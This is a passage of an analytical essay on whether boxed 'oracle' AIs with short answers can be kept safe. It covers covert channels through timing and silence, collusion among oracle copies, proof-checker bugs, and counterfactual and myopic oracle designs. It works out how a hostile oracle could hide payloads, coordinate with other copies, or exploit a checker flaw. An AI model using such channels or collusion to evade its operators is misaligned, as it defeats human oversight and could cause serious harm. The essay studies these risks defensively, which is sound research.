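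It is much harder for the oracle to send a program to people who haven't asked for one. People can eventually check the answers to most ordinary questions, so the oracle can choose freely only when either answer would seem acceptable. If one question in 20 is like this, hiding Slammer would take about 60,000 questions, or more than 16 years at ten questions a day. Somebody would also have to know which answers belonged to the program, put them together and run the result, which is far-fetched without an accomplice.

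The oracle doesn't need an accomplice if people act on each answer as they receive it. Suppose a company asks 20 yes-or-no questions while designing a data centre and follows every answer. The answers select one of about a million designs. Engineers might find nothing wrong with any single choice, even though one combination would let an intruder shut down the cooling. The company builds what the answers describe, so nobody has to decode a message. This argument is much stronger than the one about a hidden program, and it is a reason for engineers to review the finished design as well as the separate choices.

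The company could also write all 20 questions before asking any of them. There would still be about a million possible sequences of answers, but the oracle could not use an early answer to bring about a dangerous later question. If the company instead wrote the questions one at a time, it might ask about connecting the cooling system to the internet only if the oracle had first recommended a particular supplier. With a fixed list, the engineers would see that question at the start and could remove it.

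### One bit for each of a billion people

The total grows much faster when an AI answers the public. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users and sends each of them one bit a week. That adds up to 1.2 billion bits, or 150 megabytes, a week, enough for about 400,000 copies of Slammer. Sending out a copy of the one-trillion-weight model, which is 8 trillion bits, would still take about 128 years at that rate.

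For payloads, these figures overstate the danger, because no single user receives all the bits. A thief with one account gets one bit a week and would need almost five years to collect a 256-bit key. With 100 accounts, the thief would have the key in the third week. How well a per-user cap works therefore depends on how well the service can detect when one person controls many accounts.

Spreading the bits across different people doesn't reduce the AI's influence. If 1% of users ask something on which they would follow either answer, the AI makes 12 million decisions a week. It may use up to 12 million bits of free choice by tailoring its answers, or a single bit by giving everyone the same one. The single bit could do more harm, for instance if the AI used it to tell 12 million depositors to withdraw their savings on the same day. So the operators of a public service need to know how many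 people will act on an answer at once, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

### Coordination without communication

Dividing a question among isolated oracles might not prevent them from acting together, because coordination doesn't always require communication. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the main entrance, because each expects the other to think of it. Separate oracles might likewise steer towards the same future, in which some other AI takes over and gives them all the maximum reward. Each would supply a small part of a dangerous message and expect the others to supply the rest.

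Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue partly in note form, extends this worry to AIs that don't exist yet. Alice, who favours oracles, suggests asking one which of two policies would better protect the world from the dangers of AI. Bob, who doubts that oracles are both safe and useful, replies that the oracle could coordinate with future AIs, so any answer might steer the world towards a hostile one. He claims there is proof of such coordination, but the dialogue doesn't include it.

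A future AI could look up what the oracle had answered. The oracle would have the harder task of predicting that somebody would build the hostile AI and that this AI would repay a favour it no longer needed. An oracle that cared only about the current episode would gain nothing from a repayment years later. Bob's objection is much stronger for an oracle whose developers have failed to give it the goal they intended, which is the case he is mainly worried about.

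Coordination among existing oracles faces a similar difficulty, because each must predict the others very accurately. Suppose that an honest answer earns an oracle 0.8. An answer that serves as part of a dangerous message earns 1 if every other oracle sends its part, and 0.3 otherwise. If *q* is the probability that all the others cooperate, joining in is worthwhile only if

*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) > 0.8

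which means that *q* must exceed about 71%. The table shows how sure an oracle must be of each of the others if they decide independently.

| Number of oracles | Honest answer earns 0.8 | Honest answer earns 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 96.3% | 99.84% |
| 100 | 99.66% | 99.985% |

Collusion thus becomes harder as the number of oracles grows, and much harder when the oracles can expect nearly the full reward for honesty. To collude, the oracles must also choose the same message. If several messages would work and they choose different ones, the parts won't fit together.

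However, the oracles may not decide independently. A hundred copies of one program are likely to reason alike, so a copy that can predict one other can probably predict all of them. The required confidence then falls from 99.66% back towards 71%, so the need for accurate prediction gives the least protection when the oracles are copies. Operators would probably use copies, because training a hundred different systems would cost far more.

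Whether the copies collude then depends largely on how they make decisions. A *causal* decision-maker considers only the effects of its own answer and takes the other copies' answers as given. It will be honest if it expects them to be honest, but will collude if it has separate reasons to expect them to send their parts. A *superrational* decision-maker assumes that its copies will reach the same conclusion it does. It therefore compares a reward of 0.8 if they are all honest with a reward of 1 if they all collude, and chooses to collude. Nobody knows which kind of reasoning a future oracle would use, and these calculations are based on invented rewards, not experiments.

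Oracles that answer in turn don't need such accurate predictions. If the second oracle can see the first one's answer, it can complete the message, and even a causal decision-maker has a reason to do so. Operators can prevent this by settling each reward before they ask the next question, or by having isolated oracles answer at the same time. But they can only do this with their own oracles, and if they publish an answer, someone else's oracle may read it in the news.

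### When the answer comes, and whether it comes

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Bob first objects that even an answer of a few bits has a "timing problem". Alice thinks the operators can obviously deal with that by controlling when the answer arrives. They can, but if they forget to, the timing may leak more information than the answer contains.

Suppose an oracle may say "yes" or "no" at any second within an hour. An observer with a clock can distinguish 3,600 possible times, which carry up to 11.8 bits, and the answer itself adds one more. An oracle meant to send one bit can therefore send nearly 13. If the observer knows only the minute in which the answer arrived, the total is still about 7 bits.

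The operators could hold every answer until the hour is up. The timing would then reveal nothing, but an answer that was ready after one minute would arrive 59 minutes late. They could instead allow four release times, perhaps after a minute, ten minutes, an hour and a day. The choice of release time would add at most two bits, and people would get answers to easy questions sooner.

Even with a fixed release time, the oracle can stay silent, which counts as another possible answer. The operators could publish "no" whenever it failed to reply. That would hide the failure from outsiders, but the people who needed the answer couldn't tell it from a real "no" either. Error messages and electricity use can also carry information if the oracle can influence them and someone outside can observe them.

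### Why some leaks remain

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argue that in many practical systems, nobody can remove every unintended channel. They studied computers that hold both secret and ordinary data. Information must flow from the ordinary side to the secret side, and it is hard to make this flow reliable without letting some information back.

One example is a payroll system. An ordinary program signals a confidential program to calculate the week's pay, waits for confirmation, and then resets the record of hours worked. If it didn't wait, it might erase hours that the confidential program hadn't read yet. But the confidential program can leak information by varying when it confirms.

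Earlier researchers had proposed sending the ordinary program an immediate blank reply and keeping old copies of the hours for the confidential program to read later. This closes the channel, but the ordinary program no longer learns whether its message arrived. Storage is also limited, so the computer must eventually delete old copies, perhaps before the confidential program has read them. Operators of an oracle would face a similar tradeoff if they stopped it from reporting that it had misunderstood a question or run out of memory.

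### Short messages through slow channels

Engineers usually measure a channel by its *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can reliably send information in the long run. Moskowitz and Kang show that a channel with zero capacity can still leak a secret. In one of their examples, the doubling channel that Carrara later described, each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. This channel has zero capacity, but it sends four bits without error in 15 ticks. A simpler channel sends 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise afterwards. Its capacity is also zero, but 100 bits are enough to pick out one message from about 10^30.

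Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose using a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. Like the criterion Carrara prefers for fixed-source systems, it sets limits on a leaked message's length, time and fidelity. All three matter, because a ten-bit message may be harmless if it takes a week to leak but not if it takes one second, and a badly garbled message may be useless to its recipient.

Fidelity is harder to judge than length or time. Suppose a 20-bit code leaks through a noisy channel and each bit has a 90% chance of arriving correctly. The whole code arrives intact only about 12% of the time. But if the recipient can also try every code that differs from the received one in one or two places, for 211 codes in all, the chance of success rises to about 68%. The operators therefore need to know how many attempts the recipient gets, because noise protects much better when a lock closes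 for good after one wrong code.

The criterion doesn't specify acceptable values. Moskowitz and Kang expect operators to set stricter ones for more sensitive messages, and operators of an oracle could base them on the baseline harm. If a random 20-bit message would be too dangerous, the operators must keep the total leak below 20 bits over the whole period in which an accomplice could collect it.

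A rule that limits only the rate of a hidden channel can still let short messages through. Suppose the rule allows up to one bit a second. An AI would need about 250,000 years to send 8 trillion bits of weights, but less than five minutes to send a 256-bit key and 50 minutes to send a program the size of the Slammer worm. Moskowitz and Kang criticise the US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (1985) for using the word "bandwidth" when it means capacity, but a standard that used the right word could still miss short messages.

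### Paying for a smaller leak

Operators can reduce a channel's capacity by making each signal take longer or by adding noise. Both can also slow honest work. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a database that accepts an update only if every user with a copy agrees. The person who requests the update learns whether it succeeded but not who rejected it. A saboteur with access to secrets can send up to one bit per attempt by rejecting the update or letting it through.

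The system can obscure this signal by making the other users reject updates at random. The table gives results for the paper's model with 13 other users. The leak figures are for a system with the saboteur present, while the delay figures are for an honest system, in which the saboteur and the person requesting the update behave like the other 13.

| Chance that each user rejects | Largest leak, in bits per attempt | Average attempts per successful update |
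|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.030 | 28 |
| 30% | 0.005 | 211 |

At a rejection rate of 20%, the leak per attempt falls by 97%, but an honest update takes 28 attempts. Over those attempts, the saboteur can send about 0.84 bits, slightly less than the one bit that could leak per update without noise. At a rejection rate of 30%, the leak per successful update is slightly more than one bit. In this example, the noise protects the secret mainly by reducing the number of updates the database completes.

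Moskowitz and Kang also report that a device called the pump reduces the leak without sacrificing performance when the ordinary and secret sides work at about the same speed. The pump sits between the two sides, stores each incoming message and confirms it after a partly random delay. The delay depends on an average of recent response times, so a saboteur can't signal much by confirming one message early or late. A similar buffer could hide exactly when an oracle finished, although the oracle might still shift the average slowly by being fast one week and slow the next.

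### How a leak grows with use

Over years of use, the total information a system leaks may grow linearly, as with the daily oracle, or only logarithmically, as with the alarm that sounds only once. For finite systems without randomness, Mestel's theorem rules out any rate in between, such as growth in proportion to the square root of time.

His example of logarithmic growth is a scheduler for a resource that two people share. The second person has priority until the first asks for the resource. The first person then keeps it until they first stop using it, when priority returns to the second person for good. The first person can signal only by choosing when to start and when to stop. In 1,000 steps there are about 500,000 ways to do this, which carry about 19 bits. After a million steps, the total is only about 39 bits, whereas a system that passes on one bit per step would have sent a million.

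Mestel calls logarithmic growth "safe" and linear growth "dangerous" because of how much each helps someone guess a secret. If one bit leaks at every step, each step halves the number of possibilities, and a 256-bit key is fully known after 256 steps. The scheduler would leak 39 bits in a million steps, leaving 217 bits of the key to guess.

But like the doubling channel, systems with logarithmic growth have zero capacity and can still leak a short message. Mestel accepts that "safe" won't be the right word in every situation, and that people may care more about exactly how much can leak in a fixed time. Linear growth can also be less urgent than it sounds. If a channel leaks one bit a fortnight, its leakage grows linearly, but it takes almost ten years to send a 256-bit key.

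Operators can apply the theorem to an oracle by treating the AI as the sender and analysing the software that decides which of its outputs people see, so they don't have to analyse the AI itself. That software might have only a few thousand states, and Mestel's method for telling the two kinds of growth apart is efficient for systems of that size. If the software makes random choices, operators can treat those choices as if the AI controlled them. The theorem still holds, though it may overstate the leak. In 2019, Mestel left open how the leak grows when the choices are truly random.

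This gives operators another reason to check each answer before they ask the next question. Suppose an oracle picks one of 32 answers every day for 1,000 days. Without any checks, it can send 5,000 bits. Now suppose each question has one right answer, the operators can verify it at once, and they shut the oracle down permanently after its first mistake. The oracle can choose only the day of its mistake and which of the 31 wrong answers to give, or make no mistake. That makes 31,001 possibilities, or about 15 bits, and the number of bits grows logarithmically with the number of days. But if one question in 50 has two answers that would pass the check, the oracle gains 20 bits over 1,000 days and 200 over 10,000, so the growth is linear again.

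## Is an answer short enough to be safe still useful?

An oracle has the least opportunity to do harm when each question has one right answer and something checks that answer before anyone acts on it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice restricts an oracle further each time Bob finds a way for it to do harm, until she arrives at an extreme version of this setup.

Alice first proposes keeping an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link for its answers. Bob replies that a far smarter system might be able to affect the radio waves through the currents in its circuits. Alice then puts the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could still manipulate the people who read its answers, so she decides not to tell it about people either. He thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. She limits the answers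 to a few bits, but Bob wouldn't trust an AI with the wrong goals even to choose between two policies.

Alice's last design is the *provability oracle*. People write a mathematical statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a short list of assumptions from which mathematicians can derive almost all of mathematics. The proof goes to a mechanical checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. The operators then destroy the checker with thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel. Bob accepts that this might work, "but unfortunately it's now useless".

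### A proof that nobody reads

A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A computer can check this line by line without understanding the subject. Even if the AI wrote a billion lines and filled them with arguments for its release, the checker would test only whether each step is valid, and people would see only a 1 or a 0, not the text.

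The AI doesn't fully control even that one bit. If the checker is sound, the AI can get a 0 by withholding a proof, but it can't get a 1 for a statement that has no proof. A 0 therefore means only that the AI failed or refused to prove the statement. The operators can also ask for a proof that the statement is false, but they learn very little if that result is 0 too.

All this depends on the checker being correct. Many mathematicians now write formal proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program, the *kernel*, checks the proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar, an expert on such methods, published a Lean proof, made with the help of AI, that appeared to refute the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. ITHome's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026) explains that Kumar then found that a bug in the kernel allowed the same method to make Lean accept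 any false statement. Lean's developers released a fix on the day they received the report. A boxed AI that knew of such a bug could get a 1 for any statement, even a false one.

A malicious proof might also attack the computer that checks it. The developers of Lean list "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for their strictest procedure. A tool called comparator compiles the proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, one or more checkers compare the data with a statement that people wrote separately. According to the tool's page in Lean's package index, its guarantee holds only under certain conditions, such as that the sandbox works and that, if the operators use two kernels, at least one is correct. I find these conditions much easier to believe than the claim that nobody would fall for a superintelligence's arguments.

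### Knowing what to prove

Alice suggests asking the oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is provable. Bob asks how that would save the world. He wants a *pivotal* achievement, one that would protect the world from other dangerous AIs for at least a while. Alice says the oracle could advance mathematics further than humans could in two hundred years, but Bob sees that as one more contribution among many.

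Bob argues that the oracle can settle only statements that somebody has already made precise. He speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which works on the mathematics of safe AI. Its researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems would be worth proving. Once they have an exact statement, they almost always find out whether it is true within perhaps a week. Bob estimates that Alice's oracle would put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but his own only a week or a month ahead.

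Alice then proposes that the AI suggest the theorems too. It might outline a design for a safe AI and prove something about it. Bob fears that it would hide a trick in the design, and a valid proof wouldn't rule that out, because it covers only the properties stated in the theorem. People could write the theorem themselves, but that is the hardest part of the work, and letting the AI write it again gives the AI thousands of bits to choose.

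Bob's evidence comes from the experience of one small group, and his estimate is offhand. His premise seems right for a field with few agreed definitions, but it is much weaker where people already have a precise statement and badly need to know whether it is true.

### AI mathematics in 2026

A partial test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

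Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. They found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

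A valid proof can also differ from the proof people think they have. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem by a different method. A provability oracle would not have this mismatch, because it would release no paper, but its operators would still have to make sure that the formal statement meant what they intended.

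Alice's example came true in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, which Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes as too much for any human to digest. Volunteers certified it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it. Two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

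IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understood the proof. People therefore accepted the hypothesis much as they would accept a 1 from an oracle that outputs only whether a statement is provable.

Even without the proof, the verdict has some value because it confirms many results that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. But it has no immediate practical applications, as IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out. Someone who was already 99% sure of the hypothesis learns only about 0.014 bits from hearing that it is true, and would probably do nothing differently.

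A yes-or-no answer can be more useful when it is surprising. In October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Researchers had long assumed it was true. From a single 1, meaning "false", they would have learned that faster methods might exist, though not how to find one.

Destroying the proof also destroys whatever else people might have learned from it. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reports that outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, found that an OpenAI proof contained the solution to a harder problem than the one the company had posed. They could not have found it without reading the proof.

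The best case against Bob comes from software. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes companies building AI systems to prove in Lean that programs behave as intended. Suppose engineers want to know whether a program they have written can ever write data outside its own part of the computer's memory, a mistake attackers often exploit. They state as a theorem that it can't, the AI supplies a proof, and the checker outputs 1. One bit is enough here, because the engineers already have the program and the AI wrote none of it. Metz cautions that somebody must first specify how the software should behave, and that it may still fail in ways its designers didn't anticipate. That is Bob's difficulty again, but it is far easier to specify that a program must stay within its memory than to specify that an AI must be safe.

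These results make it hard to call a provability oracle useless in general, but Bob's narrower claim, that it would not prevent a catastrophe, still looks plausible. The physicist Edward Witten called OpenAI's October proof about Yang-Mills theory a "very important milestone" but doubted that it would change how physicists work, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Verified software could make some catastrophes less likely, but it would not stop someone else from building a dangerous AI.

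### Solutions that people have to use

On 24 November OpenAI published a claimed faster method for multiplying matrices, the large tables of numbers that AI systems process constantly. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), such methods could affect AI training and scientific simulations if engineers can make them efficient on real hardware. A short answer confirming only that a faster method exists wouldn't speed up any computer, because people need the method itself. This method might also speed up the AI development that worries Bob.

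Fischer's proposal for using an untrusted AI extends Alice's design to every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose a university needs a timetable for 500 exams in which no student has two exams at once. Finding one may be very hard, but a computer can check a finished timetable quickly. The AI sends its timetable to the checker, which reports only that a valid one exists. The same arrangement works for any problem in the class NP, where a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer if given the right evidence.

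But the university needs the timetable itself to run its exams, not just a 1, and releasing the timetable reopens the channel that the checker had closed. If a million timetables are valid, the AI can send about 20 bits by choosing among them. That may not matter much for exams, but if people ask for the design of a machine, the AI can choose a valid design with a flaw that the checker doesn't test for.

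A commenter similarly objected that learning whether a design exists is not very useful when finding it may still be extremely hard. Fischer replied that people can recover the whole solution through yes-or-no questions. They describe each timetable as a string of zeros and ones, and ask whether any valid timetable starts with 0. If the answer is yes, they write down 0, and otherwise 1. They then ask whether any valid timetable starts with the digits they have so far followed by 0, and repeat this for each remaining digit. If a description is 1,000 bits long, 1,000 questions produce the first valid timetable in numerical order. Only one timetable can be first, so the AI cannot choose which one people get.

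A "no" is harder to check, because no single timetable can prove that a workable one doesn't exist. Fischer relies on *interactive proofs*, in which the checker asks the AI random questions. In a simple version, a colour-blind inspector tests someone's claim that two balls have different colours. The inspector hides the balls, chooses at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the balls are identical, a liar can only guess, and has about one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row. Computer scientists have proved that interactive proofs can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Fischer doesn't know how much extra computation the AI would need, and the method may be impractical if it needs too much.

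The AI can also refuse to answer. If the operators published each digit immediately and stopped at the first refusal, the AI could choose among 1,001 outcomes, or about 10 bits. If they release only a complete timetable, it can choose between the timetable and nothing. Fischer still considers refusals a potentially fatal problem, because an AI could use them to steer people towards other questions. People could commit in advance to what they will ask after each result, but Fischer concedes that this might severely limit what they can achieve.

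Fischer partly agrees with Bob about usefulness. Fischer thinks proofs, software and hardware designs would be impressive but not pivotal. A design for nanotechnology, machines built molecule by molecule, might be pivotal. But somebody would first have to state mathematically what the machine must do, and any omission could make even the first valid design dangerous.

### What ten bits can be worth

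An oracle's answer can also be useful without a proof if people can test it. Suppose chemists have made 1,024 compounds, one of which cures a disease. If they test the compounds in random order, they will need about 512 trials on average. An oracle can name the right compound in ten bits, and one trial then shows whether it works.

The arithmetic that limits harm also limits this benefit. If no answer does more harm than good, the best of 2^*n* answers can do at most 2^*n* times as much good as a random one does on average. With one cure among the 1,024 compounds, the oracle raises the chance of success from one in 1,024 to certainty, which is the largest improvement ten bits allow. If 100 of the compounds are cures, a random choice already succeeds almost 10% of the time, so even a perfect oracle raises the chance of success only about tenfold.

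The same number of bits can therefore help much less than it can hurt. Among 1,024 research projects, the best might be worth three times the average, so a perfectly helpful oracle would triple the expected value compared with choosing at random. If one of the projects would cause a disaster, a hostile oracle would raise the chance of disaster from about one in a thousand to certainty by picking it.

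*Contest*, which Armstrong posted in 2019, includes a way to choose among a million AI safety projects without defining what makes a project good. The oracle names one team, and people pick another at random. After a year, people judge which team did better and reward the oracle if its choice did. This avoids Bob's difficulty, because people only have to compare finished work.

An oracle can earn almost the full reward without naming the best project. If judges always recognise the better project, the best one beats a random rival almost every time, and one that barely makes the top 1% still wins 99% of the time. The oracle can therefore name any of the top 10,000 projects and lose at most one percentage point of its expected reward. That leaves it about 13 of its 20 bits for sending a message or favouring a project for other reasons.

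Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020) covers entries for a counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. The best ideas asked the oracle what humans would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entry asked it to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum if nobody saw its answer. Another asked for the message that people would most want to send to themselves a week earlier. Both could save researchers a great deal of time, but their answers would take pages of ordinary text, so a low-bandwidth oracle could not give them. Nobody tested any of the entries on a real system.

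### Getting more benefit than harm

The number of bits limits benefit and harm by the same factor, so people have to separate the two in other ways. They can start by removing risky options from the list the oracle chooses from. Suppose the chemists remove the 512 compounds that they understand least, which leaves the oracle with one bit less of useful choice. If the only cure was equally likely to be any of the compounds, there is a 50% chance that they removed it. But if they also removed all the dangerous compounds, even a hostile oracle can no longer poison anyone.

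Testing an answer after the oracle gives it can also help. Suppose ten of the original 1,024 compounds are dangerous, and each of the ten has an independent 1% chance of being able to pass a safety trial. Without a trial, a hostile oracle can always cause harm. With the trial, it can cause harm only if at least one of the ten would pass, which has a probability of about 9.6%. A random choice followed by the same trial would cause harm only about once in 10,000 times. The hostile oracle is therefore still nearly a thousand times as dangerous as a random choice, but the trial makes people much safer. A working drug would pass the same trial, so its benefit remains.

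Questions with only one acceptable answer allow the widest gap between how useful an answer can be and how much freedom the AI has to choose a harmful one. A random string of 1,000 bits will almost never be a valid exam timetable, so the right string can be far more useful than a random one. Yet if a checker accepts only the first valid timetable in a fixed order, a hostile AI can only deliver it or withhold it. The possible benefit can therefore grow with the number of possible answers without giving the AI more power to choose a harmful one, as long as the number of answers it can get past the checker stays the same.

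Allowing only questions with one right answer that a computer can check protects people from the AI's choices, but not from other people who misuse the AI. If a thief asked for the secret key to a bank's payment system, that question would qualify, and the checker would confirm the key and release it.

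## Which designs remove the AI's power or motive to choose a harmful answer?

Few of the questions people would want to ask a superintelligence have a single right answer that a computer can check. Requests for forecasts, research plans or machine designs usually have many acceptable answers, so the AI can choose among them. Some AI designs try to make that choice harmless without shortening the answers. Most of them change what the AI can gain by its choice, while quantilizers make the choice partly random.

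### An oracle that answers as if nobody will read

An ordinary oracle can profit from the effect its answer has on readers. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke propose alongside the low-bandwidth oracle, gets a reward only when it has no readers. If investors want to know a company's profit three months from now, the procedure is as follows:

1. The oracle writes a forecast, which can be as long as it likes.
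2. A random device decides whether to hide the forecast, with a chance of, say, 1%. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators end the episode at once with a reward of zero and shut the oracle down. Only then do they read the forecast.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automated system stores it, waits three months, compares it with the actual profit and rewards the oracle accordingly.

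The reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *o* is the forecast and *F* is the actual profit. *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster who can't influence the profit does best by stating its honest expectation. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 always misses by 2 and scores −4. A forecast of 8 is right half the time but scores −8 on average, so the oracle says 6.

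The oracle can ignore every case without an erasure, because its reward is then zero whatever it wrote. After an erasure, its forecast can't affect the profit, because nobody has seen it. The best forecast is therefore the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. A message that persuaded the operators to open the box would gain the oracle nothing, since they would read it only after its episode had ended.

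This design helps in the bank example, where an oracle rewarded for accuracy would ruin the bank by predicting its failure. If the bank would fail 3% of the time without any announcement, a counterfactual oracle forecasts 3%. Depositors still react a little. If the true chance of failure after an announced forecast of *p* is 0.05 + 0.94*p*, it rises to about 8%, so the forecast is slightly wrong but the bank will probably survive.

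The design also restores useful warnings. If a bridge has a 60% chance of collapsing when nobody acts, the counterfactual oracle forecasts a 60% chance, because it describes a world in which no engineer has been warned. The engineers read the forecast and repair the bridge, so it doesn't collapse.

### Twenty-six imaginary companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the forecast, the first company earned 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0 for the last. When people did see it, profits followed the rule described earlier, 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from the hidden forecasts.

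The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, because the network kept predicting what each company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast. Once the network has learned this perfectly, a published forecast of *x* leads to a profit of 1.3*x*. The forecast is then 1.8 too low for the company that would have earned 6, and 7.5 too low for the most profitable one. If people ask about all 26 companies equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts is about 19.

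How much this matters depends on how people use the forecast. Multiplying every profit by 1.3 leaves the companies in the same order, so an investor looking for the most profitable one would still find it, but a company that used the forecast to set its budget would overestimate its profit by 30%.

The experiment confirms the algebra, but the network is as simple as the one that picked companies from a list, so the result is not evidence that a powerful system trained this way would ignore its readers.

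### What the operators must do after an erasure

Automatic scoring limits which questions the operators can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure and the scoring system receives the result. The operators must therefore be willing to pay for a trial even when nobody will see the forecast. They also need a scoring system that the forecast can't corrupt, since a forecast that exploited a bug in it could get full marks.

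After an erasure, the operators have no answer and will be tempted to put the same question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this because the first oracle could foresee it. The first oracle's best forecast would then describe a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. If the first oracle expected that answer to start a run on the bank, it would predict a run, and people would read that prediction in 99 cases out of 100.

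A commenter under *Oracle paper* suggests having the oracle assume that all its later answers will be hidden too, so that people could safely ask again. Armstrong replies that the oracle would then describe a very unlikely world. With a 1% chance of erasure, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million, and the oracle would have to predict how a very frustrated user would behave. He would rather make erasures less frequent and forbid repeated questions.

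Making erasures less frequent also slows the oracle's learning. It learns only from episodes with an erasure, so at a rate of 1% it needs 100,000 episodes to get 1,000 it can learn from. The operators can partly offset this by asking many questions in one episode and adding up the scores.

When erasures are rare, the oracle also loses little by sending a dangerous message. Another commenter imagines an oracle that treats its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles have done. If it sends a message that would help to free oracles, it may conclude that an earlier one probably did the same, took power and is about to release it before the operators can shut it down. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 after an erasure, the dangerous message scores 0.3, and release is worth 1. At an erasure rate of 1%, honesty is worth only 0.005 more on average, so the dangerous message is the better choice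 if sending it raises the oracle's estimate of the chance of sudden release by more than about half a percentage point. At an erasure rate of 10%, it would have to raise the estimate by about five percentage points.

That reasoning is strange, and an oracle that considered only the effects of its own answer would not follow it. But the same arithmetic applies to any flaw that gives the oracle a small chance of reward when people read its answer. A developer who makes erasures rarer needs to be more certain that no such flaw exists.

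### A reward that ends before the door opens

Cohen and colleagues' Boxed Myopic AI, which works with a human operator in a sealed room, also collects its last reward before its output can affect anything outside the room. Unlike with the counterfactual oracle, a person reads its output from the start. The operator types in the rewards, so the AI can work on tasks that no program could score, such as proposing a research agenda.

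A second person, the mentor, sometimes takes over the AI's side of the conversation for a whole episode, more often when the AI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that these episodes become rare and that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They expect the AI to do far better than the mentor, because it would draw every conclusion its observations support.

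The safety result depends on the AI's preference for models of the world that need little memory, which should stop it from expecting outside events to change its reward. Each model gets a starting weight that shrinks with the memory it uses during an episode:

weight ∝ β<sup>ℓ</sup>

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a model that needs ten more cells than another starts with one ten-billionth of the other's weight. A model in which only events in the room affect the reward can treat the rest of the world as frozen until the episode ends, then work out what happened outside using unlimited memory. A model in which the AI's words affect its reward through outside events has to track those events during the episode, which should take more cells.

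Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if its rewards don't depend on events outside the room that the AI caused in the same episode. They prove that the AI's probability of eventually using only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. An AI that plans with a benign model has no incentive to seek power outside the room.

The proof assumes that a true description of the world is among the models the AI considers, which is why the algorithm needs so much computation. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. The evidence for this second assumption is slight. Among programs with above-median scores on OpenAI Gym, a public collection of simulated tasks, memory use grew with the size of the simulated environment. Cohen and colleagues present this only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

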